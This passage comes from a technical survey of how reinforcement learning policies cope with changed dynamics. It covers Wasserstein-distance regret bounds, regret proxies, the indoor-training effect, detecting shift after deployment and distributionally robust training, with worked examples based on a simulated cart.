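with K for a fixed action. For the cart at γ = 0.95, this is 3,333 times δ in metres. Returns on the 5 m track can't differ by more than 100, so cells of 3 cm guarantee nothing. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the cells would have to be 0.3 mm wide, which makes about 33,000 of them on a track that is 10 m from end to end. A second coordinate with the same range and resolution would raise the number to about a billion.

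The other error comes from finite data, and smaller cells make it worse because each one receives fewer transitions. Zhou and colleagues describe their rates as parametric, which usually means the error shrinks as 1/√N with N observations. But they study a fixed set of cells, and high-dimensional problems still need more data because they need more cells.

For the single run, they also assume that the agent keeps returning to every cell, and that averages along the run approach their long-term values about as fast as averages of independent samples would. A cart that receives random pushes of at most 0.4 violates the first assumption on the 5 m track. It keeps rolling back towards the mark and eventually stays within 2 m of it. The log will therefore contain almost no data from the rest of the track, however long the run lasts.

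The faster rate also helps explain why Zhou and colleagues keep the regret bound with the factor 1/(1 − γ)². The only value function in that bound is the real environment's, which doesn't depend on the sample. The simple argument about averages doesn't apply to the learned model's value function, because that function depends on the sample. Since the real value function is unknown, an engineer can use the result to work out how much data is enough in principle, but not how large the discrepancy is.

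Much less data is needed when the dynamics are known except for the noise. Suppose the cart moves to 0.8s + a + w, where w is random with an unknown distribution. Each transition gives one value of w, s′ − 0.8s − a, and values from all parts of the track can be pooled into one sample. On the tilted track with no other noise, w is always 0.1, so one transition is enough to learn it. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a special case of model learning and derive convergence rates for it, which are parametric for discounted costs under additional smoothness conditions. Some such condition is natural, because the same noise sample has to give accurate averages at every state and action at once.

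### CHIRPs and the correlation with regret

The bounds give only an upper limit on loss, so even an accurate distance might predict it poorly. *CHIRPs* (Birkbeck, Sobey and colleagues, 2024) tests this relation directly. A CHIRP, or change-induced regret proxy, is any quantity calculated from two environments that predicts how much a policy from one will lose in the other. The paper's example is the W1 distance between transition distributions, where a transition includes the next state and the reward.

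They compare it with a scaled form of deployment regret. For a policy that is optimal in the old environment, this is

(best return − the policy's return) / (best return − worst return),

with all three returns measured in the new environment. A value of 0 means that the old policy is still optimal, and 1 means that no policy does worse. The scale can exaggerate small losses. At the site with the better ramp, the delivery robot that keeps to the corridor arrives 80% of the time instead of 100%. The corridor is also the worst route available there, so the scaled regret is 1.

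SimpleGrid, the first test environment, is a 20 by 20 grid in which an agent walks to a goal. Birkbeck and colleagues generated 10,500 variants by moving the agent's starting position and the goal, and calculated W1 and the scaled regret for each. The Pearson correlation between the two, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, was 0.875, and the Spearman correlation, which uses only their rank order, was 0.861.

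This relation is strong, but it provides little evidence about changes in dynamics because the rules of movement were the same in every variant. The state includes the goal's coordinates, so W1 mostly reflects how far the goal moved. The reward at each step is a penalty proportional to the agent's distance from the goal, so a policy that walks to the old goal loses more when the new one is further away.

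The other test used ten tasks from MetaWorld, in which a simulated robot arm does jobs such as turning a dial or unlocking a door. Birkbeck and colleagues trained 20 agents on each task, then added growing errors to the states they observed and the actions they took, to imitate worn sensors and motors. The Pearson correlation between distance and regret fell to 0.60, and the Spearman correlation was 0.70. A linear fit on distance would account for about 77% of the variation in regret in SimpleGrid but only 36% in MetaWorld.

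Birkbeck and colleagues attribute the wider spread to the tasks, in which agents tend to either succeed or fail, with few results in between. The distance doesn't measure how close the policy already is to failing, as in the earlier examples of ledges and falling robots.

They estimated W1 in MetaWorld by extending the simulator so that it could start in any state, then trying the same states and actions before and after the change. Each comparison took about ten seconds. The estimates varied 14% less when they chose states and actions to cover the range of rewards instead of choosing them uniformly. On SimpleGrid, uniform sampling was better, and 15 state-action pairs gave nearly the same answer as all 1,296. The grid is an unusually easy case because moving the goal changes the next state by the same amount everywhere.

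The proxy is also limited because W1 is symmetric, while regret depends on which environment came first. In addition, the same distance can correspond to different regret in different environments. In MetaWorld, agents lost everything at much smaller distances than in SimpleGrid. This is partly due to units, since multiplying all rewards by ten changes W1, which includes the reward as a coordinate, but not the scaled regret. Birkbeck and colleagues fit a curve for each environment to predict regret from distance, but this requires regret measurements from that environment, which the proxy was supposed to replace.

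The distance was still useful for deciding which tasks should share a policy. Birkbeck and colleagues grouped the ten MetaWorld tasks so that distances within a group were small, and trained one policy per group while the task changed at random. Near the end of training, these agents succeeded in 79.7% of episodes, compared with 64.7% for agents that learned their own grouping and 64.9% for a single policy for all tasks. Choosing groups is easier than predicting a loss because it requires only a rough ranking of distances.

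### Better results from training in the wrong environment

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) found cases where training in a different environment led to a smaller loss than training in the deployment environment itself, so a larger distance does not always predict a larger loss. The name comes from tennis, where a player might learn the basic strokes faster indoors than in the wind.

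They built small versions of three Atari games and varied the layouts, the opponents' behaviour and the amount of noise to get 60 environments: 33 for PacMan, 18 for Pong and 9 for Breakout. To add noise, they listed all states of a game, drew a Gaussian random number for each possible transition, divided it by the number of states and added the result to the transition's probability. They then rescaled the probabilities so that they added up to 1. The standard deviation was 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise.

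About half of the random numbers are negative, and a negative number would make the probability of an impossible transition negative too. If negative probabilities are set to zero, transitions that are impossible in the original game receive roughly 4% of the probability at each step at the low setting and 17% at the high setting. These figures are close to the total variation distance from the original game, so the noise level does not measure W1.

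In each comparison, one agent trained in the original game and another in the noisy version. Both then played the noisy version. The agents used Q-learning or SARSA, which both keep a table of action values and update it after each move. Bono and colleagues trained each agent for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over 500 agents.

The agent trained in the noise-free game often scored higher. This held in all three games, with both learning methods and at both noise levels, and the reported differences were statistically significant. It also happened with more meaningful changes, such as ghosts that teleport in PacMan. Bono and colleagues describe these as "several" cases among the 60 environments but don't give a proportion, so the results show that the effect occurs in these games but not how common it is. In other cases, including one PacMan layout with randomly moving ghosts, the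 agent trained with noise did better.

To explain the difference, they recorded which state-action pairs each agent had tried. Where training without noise was worse, the pairs explored by the two agents differed more on average. Where it was as good or better, the agents had mostly explored the same pairs. This explanation is plausible because an agent has no useful values for situations it has never encountered. However, the paper reports a correlation of 0.43 in PacMan between the difference in exploration and the advantage of noise-free training. As the paper defines these quantities, a positive correlation means that noise-free training does better when exploration differs more, which contradicts the group comparison. One of the signs may be reversed.

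### Why this does not contradict the bounds

Bono and colleagues compare two policies in the same environment. The bound on the return gap does not determine which policy will do better, because it only limits how much a single policy's return can differ between two environments.

The regret bound is more relevant to the question, because it limits how much the optimal policy from one environment can lose in another. If both agents had learned optimal policies, the one that trained in the test environment would have zero regret and could not lose. But neither agent was guaranteed to be optimal after 1,000 episodes, and deployment regret is the training regret plus the regret gap. An agent that trains in the test environment faces no shift, but it may still have learned badly. Suppose noise slows learning so much that this agent ends up 30 points below the best possible score. The other agent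 finishes 5 points below the best in the noise-free game, and the shift adds 15, so its regret in the noisy game is 20 and it wins by 10 points despite the shift.

Imperfect learning is a likely explanation. The policies may not have been optimal, even though their scores had levelled off by the end of training. Bono and colleagues took the learning settings from earlier work and did not tune them for each noisy version, so slower learning or more exploration might have closed the gap. They also report drawing new noise before each game, so the agent that trained with noise never practised in the exact environment it was tested in next, only in others of the same kind.

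The experiment refutes the rule that the best training environment is always the one closest to deployment. With a limited number of episodes, an engineer has to weigh the distance against how easily the agent learns. The noise experiments of Qian and colleagues also changed both the distance and the ease of learning at once. W1 measures only the distance, so it can't determine which environment to train in.

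It is unclear how far the result extends beyond small games. The main experiments used tables of values, with additional results for a deep Q-network, and Bono and colleagues call for tests with deep reinforcement learning and in real-world environments. Noise may be less of a problem for a robot policy trained for billions of simulated steps than for a table trained on 1,000 games.

### Detecting a shift after deployment

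Once a policy is in use, an operator may want to know whether the environment has changed without resetting anything. *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, IJCAI 2024) addresses a related problem, in which an agent continues to learn while its environment changes at unknown times. At each update, a neural network converts sequences of states, actions and rewards into lists of features. The method then calculates W1 between the latest batch of features and the previous one.

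A distance of zero is unlikely even if nothing has changed, so the method uses a *permutation test* to check whether the distance is unusually large. The test pools the two batches, splits them at random many times and recalculates the distance for each split. If the original distance exceeds nearly all of the others, the method reports a change.

Suppose an operator records where the idle cart ends three episodes on one day, at 0.00, 0.02 and 0.04 m, and three on the next, at 0.41, 0.43 and 0.45 m. W1 between the two days is 0.41 m. There are 20 ways to divide six positions into a first and a second group of three, and only the actual division and the same division with the groups swapped give a distance that large. If nothing changed between the days, the chance of such a result is therefore 2 in 20, or 10%. With five episodes a day and an equally clear separation, it would be 2 in 252,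 or 0.8%.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in ViZDoom, a first-person shooting game in which the agent sees only the screen. They changed the lighting, the textures, the number of enemies or the shape of the map. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes the method found. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Change | W1 with permutation test | Kullback–Leibler divergence with permutation test | Gap between short- and long-term rewards |
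|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and wall texture | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Texture of the medical kits | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Number of enemies | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Map shape and defended position | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The first two columns use the same test and differ only in the measure, so they are fairly direct evidence that W1 works better when the two batches hardly overlap. The advantage is least certain for changes in the number of enemies, where the standard deviation of the W1 score is 0.16. Liu and colleagues suggest that having fewer enemies affects behaviour less immediately than a change in lighting.

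Frequent changes made detection harder. In the scenario with changing lighting, the F1 score fell from 0.89 with two changes to 0.78 with four and 0.56 with nine. The agent no longer had time to settle into stable behaviour, so there was no clear pattern for a change to disrupt.

A frozen policy would avoid that problem, because learning could not alter its behaviour. Someone still has to choose how small a probability should trigger an alarm, although Liu and colleagues describe the method as free of manual thresholds. If the limit is 5%, about one check in twenty will raise a false alarm in an unchanged environment. With very large batches, the test will also detect differences too small to matter. An alarm, like unfamiliar states in a log, doesn't reveal its cause. Two of the four changes in the table affected only what the agent saw.

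The distance between behaviours is also different from the kernel distance, but the forward recursion connects them if the operator measures behaviour in the original state coordinates. When the starts are the same and K is below 1, the gap between the two state distributions can't exceed ε/(1 − K). Turned round, this gives

ε ≥ (1 − K) × the observed gap.

If the idle cart settles 0.5 m from its usual position, the kernels must differ by at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 m somewhere, which exactly matches the effect of the tilt. If the operator used features from a neural network, they would also need to know how much the network stretches distances.

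Finding no gap proves much less. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin moves in much the same way wherever the coin is, so its path gives little sign that anything has changed. Its rewards would reveal the failure, and Liu and colleagues include rewards in their features, but often nobody assigns rewards to a deployed system.

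## Training policies against a Wasserstein ball of environments

An engineer who knows roughly how far deployment may differ from training, but not in what way, can prepare the policy for every difference of that size. She treats the training kernel p as the *nominal* kernel and puts a ball around it. This *ambiguity set* contains every kernel whose next-state distributions lie within a W1 distance of ε, the radius, from the nominal ones, for all states and actions. Robust training then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

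max over π of min over p̃ in the ambiguity set of J(π, p̃),

where J(π, p̃) is the expected return of policy π under kernel p̃.

If the deployment kernel lies in the set, the policy's return in deployment is at least this worst-case return. This guarantee requires no Lipschitz constant. It covers the return but not the regret, and it assumes the starting states stay the same.

### The robust Bellman equation and its dual

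It helps to imagine an adversary who picks the next-state distribution after the agent has picked its action. The worst-case value function then satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over q of E_q[V] ],

where q ranges over all distributions within ε of p(· | s, a). This is the usual Bellman equation with an extra minimum. The minimum is the hard part, because the adversary has infinitely many distributions to choose from.

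Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, use a duality theorem by Blanchet and Murthy to reduce this choice to a single number, λ. For W1 it reads

min over q of E_q[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { E_p[ min over y of (V(y) + λ · d(x, y)) ] − λε },

where x is the state in which the agent would land under the nominal kernel. One can think of λ as a price per metre. At each x, the adversary looks for the state y with the lowest total of value and moving cost. At a low price it moves the agent much further than the budget ε allows, and at a high price it doesn't move the agent at all. The best λ lies where the two meet.

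In this example, the idle cart's value function is V(s) = −4.17|s|, and the track extends 5 m to either side. The cart would land on the mark, and ε is 0.1.

| Price λ | Adversary's choice | Dual value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | end of the track | −20.83 |
| 2 | end of the track | −11.03 |
| 4 | end of the track | −1.23 |
| 4.17 | indifferent | −0.417 |
| 6 | leaves the cart on the mark | −0.6 |

The largest entry is −0.417, while the nominal value of landing on the mark is 0. The adversary therefore reduces the cart's value by 0.417 in this step, which is 4.17 × 0.1.

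The same argument works for any value function with Lipschitz constant L_V. When λ = L_V, moving the agent to another state lowers V by no more than the penalty for the distance moved, so the inner minimum is V(x) and the dual value is E_p[V] − L_V · ε. Maximizing over λ can only raise this value, so the adversary lowers the agent's expected value by at most L_V · ε per step.

The robust objective therefore resembles ordinary return minus a penalty on steep value functions. If the cart has the free motor, idling and the policy a = −0.8s both have a return of 0 from the mark on the level track, so ordinary training does not favor either. For ε = 0.1, the worst-case return is −7.92 for idling and −1.9 for a = −0.8s. The tilted track produces exactly these returns, so it is one of the worst environments in the ball for both policies.

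The resemblance does not hold when the value function has a jump, because L_V is then infinite but the dual value is still finite if the values are bounded.

### An adversary that chooses separately everywhere

The robust Bellman equation requires the ambiguity set to be *rectangular*, meaning that the adversary can choose the next-state distribution separately for each state and action. Because these choices are independent, one can work backwards from the end of the episode, solving one small minimisation at a time. Hafsi and colleagues credit the proof that dynamic programming works for such sets to 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

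Rectangularity also allows environments that make little physical sense. A real track tilts one way along its whole length, but a rectangular adversary can tilt it to the right wherever the cart is to the right of the mark, and to the left everywhere else. Suppose the idle cart starts at −5 or 5 with equal probability. A tilt to the right produces a loss of 1.22 from the left end and 7.92 from the right end. The average is 4.57, and it is the same for a tilt to the left. The rectangular adversary produces a loss of 7.92 from both ends, so a policy trained against it is more cautious than any single tilt would justify.

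A weaker version, which Hafsi and colleagues credit to Wiesemann and colleagues, separates the choices by state but not by action. The adversary must then make one joint choice for all actions in a state, so it can't choose the worst case for each one independently.

The structure also works for planning. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) add a worst-case step to Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses an action by simulating many possible continuations from the current state. They allow Wasserstein balls among other ambiguity sets, and use a separate set for rewards. A reward set like this could account for the changed expected rewards in Cliff Walking, which a ball of transition kernels does not cover. They prove that the error in the estimated value shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the amount of search, the same rate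 as without the worst-case step.

### The average constraint of 2019

Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, first used a neural network as the adversary's model of the dynamics. On Cart Pole, the network produced physically implausible transitions in which the pole's angle changed although its angular velocity did not. They then gave the adversary a simulator and let it change only the simulator's parameters, so each environment it produced obeyed the laws of motion.

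They also limited the average distance from the reference simulator instead of the distance at every state and action. With squared distances, a limit of 0.01 allows a displacement of 10 cm everywhere, or of 1 m in one state out of a hundred and none elsewhere. An average constraint can therefore fail to provide the ball's guarantee at the states that matter, although the parameters also restrict the changes such an adversary can make.

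Since the parameters apply to the whole episode, the set isn't rectangular and dynamic programming doesn't apply. The algorithm instead adjusts the simulator's parameters until the current policy's return has nearly stopped falling, updates the policy once, and repeats. It estimates derivatives by trying random changes, so the simulator can be a black box. Abdullah and colleagues report clear gains over both standard and earlier robust methods on simulated robots. But this training can prepare the policy only for differences that the simulator's parameters describe. For example, if the simulator has no setting for latency, the ball won't include environments with delayed motors, however large its radius.

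### A policy gradient for the rectangular ball

Hafsi and colleagues use the rectangular set again and study how to improve a policy with many adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. Policy-gradient methods compute how the return changes when each parameter changes slightly. Here the worst kernel depends on the policy, so changing the policy can also change the environment in which it is evaluated.

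The solution relies on the ball not depending on the policy. If a single distribution in the ball is worst, the adversary gains only a negligible amount by choosing again after a tiny change in the policy, so one can hold that distribution fixed while differentiating. When there is a single worst distribution at every step, the result is the ordinary policy-gradient formula, applied to episodes from the current worst-case environment, with worst-case action values as weights.

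The algorithm works backwards from the last step:

1. A value network, the *critic*, learns the worst-case values. For each nominal next state it finds the state y to which the adversary would move the agent, and it tunes λ until the average displacement uses up the budget.
2. The derivative of the later values, evaluated at the displaced states, passes back to the current step.
3. The policy's parameters move in the direction that raises the worst-case return.

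The argument fails if several distributions are equally bad. When the idle cart would land on the mark, the adversary can move it 0.1 m to the left or right with the same loss to the agent. Suppose increasing one parameter raises the value on the right and lowers it on the left by the same amount. The adversary will then choose the left if the parameter increases and the right if it decreases. The worst-case value falls in both cases, so no single gradient describes the change. Hafsi and colleagues derive separate formulas for increases and decreases, which take the lowest or highest expected change over all the worst distributions.

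Such ties are especially common with W1. A 2% chance of moving the cart 5 m uses the same budget as a certain move of 0.1 m and causes the same loss, 0.417. The paper allows any W_q, which averages the q-th power of the distance. With q = 2 and the same radius, the rare long move uses fifty times the budget. Hafsi and colleagues say that conditions strong enough to rule out ties would exclude models with q = 1, so the simple gradient suits W2 better than W1, the distance used in most of the bounds.

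With finitely many states and actions, they can handle ties exactly. The adversary's problem at each step is then a linear programme over transport plans, and its ball has finitely many corners. The worst-case return is therefore the minimum of finitely many smooth functions, one for each combination of corners. In their exact method, they search for a policy change that improves the return for every combination that is currently worst or nearly worst. They prove that the worst-case return never falls between updates and that the limit is a policy that no small change can improve to first order, although a better policy may exist elsewhere.

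On small problems with a known exact solution, the policy-gradient method came close to the optimal robust policies. Passing the derivative back through all later steps was important for accuracy. These results support the gradient calculation, but they don't show that a Wasserstein ball is the right way to describe how a simulator differs from a robot.

### A shift in the data and another in deployment

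An engineer may have little data from the robot itself and a lot from a simulator or a different robot. Training on the combined data introduces one shift before the policy is in use, and wear on the robot can introduce another afterwards. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both shifts.

Qiao and colleagues first measured how fragile an existing method is. They used it to train a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on expert data from the target robot and a million transitions from a version with restricted joints. They then changed the target robot's movement at three levels of severity. The policy's performance fell by 40.9% at the medium level and 72.4% at the hard level. With only a tenth of the target data, the drops were larger at every level. They attribute this to the small dataset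 giving an inaccurate picture of the target dynamics, which the policy then fits too closely.

Their method, DROCO, applies the ordinary Bellman update to transitions from the target robot and a robust one to transitions from the other source. The robust update replaces the recorded next state with the worst state within a distance of ε. If that neighbourhood includes every next state the target robot could have reached, the learned value is never too optimistic. It can be too pessimistic by at most

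2γ · ε · K_Q/(1 − γ),

where K_Q is the Lipschitz constant of the learned Q function. This has the same form as the bound on deployment regret derived earlier.

For W1, the search over nearby states in Qiao and colleagues' method generally covers a smaller set of kernels than the Wasserstein ball they present as equivalent. W1 limits the average displacement, so it allows rare long jumps, while their update limits every displacement. They also guarantee that the return in deployment stays above the learned value for any sufficiently small Wasserstein shift, but this can fail for the same reason, for example if the shift adds a rare jump off a ledge.

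Choosing ε by hand would also make the policy too cautious when the two robots differ greatly. In practice, DROCO trains several models on the target data, predicts the next state with each, and uses the prediction with the lowest value. The policy is then most cautious where the predictions differ most. This works well if the predictions differ where they are wrong, but models trained on the same small dataset can also make the same error.

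### Choosing the radius

An example with a ledge shows that the shape of the set matters as well as its size. Suppose the cart has the free motor and starts on the mark, with a ledge 5 cm to the right. As before, a cart that falls stays down and receives −5 at every step. The robust policy stops some way to the left of the mark to guard against a fall. The table shows its position and return at γ = 0.95, on the level track and on one that tilts by 0.1 m per step.

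| Radius ε (m) | W1 ball: stops at (m) | Level | Tilted | Every displacement at most ε: stops at (m) | Level | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −95 | 0 | 0 | −95 |
| 0.001 | −0.25 | −4.7 | −2.8 | 0 | 0 | −95 |
| 0.01 | −0.78 | −14.9 | −13.0 | 0 | 0 | −95 |
| 0.1 | −1.78 | −33.8 | −31.9 | −0.05 | −0.95 | −0.95 |

If ε limits every displacement, 0.1 is clearly the radius to choose. Any smaller radius leaves the real tilt outside the set, and the cart falls. A radius of 0.1 prevents the fall and loses only about one point on the level track.

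With the W1 ball, by contrast, a radius of only 1 mm still lets the adversary throw the cart 30 cm with a probability of 1 in 300 at every step. A fall lowers the return so much that the cart retreats 25 cm, which is enough to survive a tilt a hundred times larger than the radius. A radius of 0.1 does include the tilt, but the cart then retreats so far that it loses 34 points on the level track. The best radius for a given shift may therefore be much smaller than the shift.

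Engineers can rarely choose the radius from data alone. Estimates of W1 from samples are too high on average and converge slowly in many dimensions, so a radius that is certain to cover the real environment may be mostly estimation error. Where the value function is smooth, the engineer can instead calculate the radius from an acceptable loss. In the worst case, the idle cart loses about 79 points per metre of radius, so an acceptable loss of 2 points allows a radius of 2.5 cm. The engineer still has to check whether the real shift is smaller than that.

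One can move the centre of the set instead of enlarging it. This worked far better for the two-legged robot of Dai and colleagues. Adapting the policy to data from the new conditions restored upright walking, while wider domain randomization produced the policy that shuffled on its knees.

### How robust methods compare in practice

The largest recent comparison of robust methods is *RobustRLlib* by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026). Its main experiment compares 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on 220 changed environments, covering locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm in the unchanged environment by its own procedure, which for some methods includes deliberate disturbances, and then froze its policy for testing.

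They sorted the changes into four levels, Q1 to Q4. For the walking and hopping robots, these are changes of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in gravity, body shape or motor strength. Other tasks have their own scales, so the levels are ranks within a task, and two changes at the same level may have very different W1 distances.

Both the robust and the standard methods scored lower as the changes grew. On a scale where 0 and 100 mark fixed reference returns for each task, the robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest level (Q1) and by 5.1 at the most severe (Q4). Robust training helped on average at every level, but its advantage was smallest under the most severe changes, where an engineer would need it most. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the advantage may come from the algorithms on which the robust methods build.

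When the dynamics changed, methods that vary or disturb the simulator, above all domain randomization, did best among agents that could interact with the environment during training. Qian and colleagues had also found that domain randomization narrowed the gap between training and deployment regret. Among agents that learned from fixed data, methods that train a generative model of the dynamics and learn from the futures it produces did best. In separate tests on Hopper, domain randomization also did best with delayed actions, while a method designed to resist false observations did best when actions were disturbed, so a method's intended purpose did not reliably predict its strengths.

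None of the benchmark's methods trains against a Wasserstein ball, so it provides no evidence for or against Wasserstein sets. The closest method is RFQI, which learns from fixed data and uses a worst-case Bellman update over a total variation ball. The benchmark still sets a demanding standard for Wasserstein sets, because domain randomization needs no adversary, dual or Lipschitz constant.

Combined changes were much harder to handle. Chen and colleagues applied several at once to Hopper and to a robot arm that pushes an object, using the strongest robust method of each kind. Both methods fell below half of their original scores. Changed dynamics did the most damage in both tasks. For Hopper, latency was second and reduced the score by about two-thirds, since a balancing robot falls when its corrections are delayed. For the arm, a displaced goal was second and reduced the score by about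 a quarter. No ball around the transition kernel would have included that change unless the goal's position was part of the dynamics.
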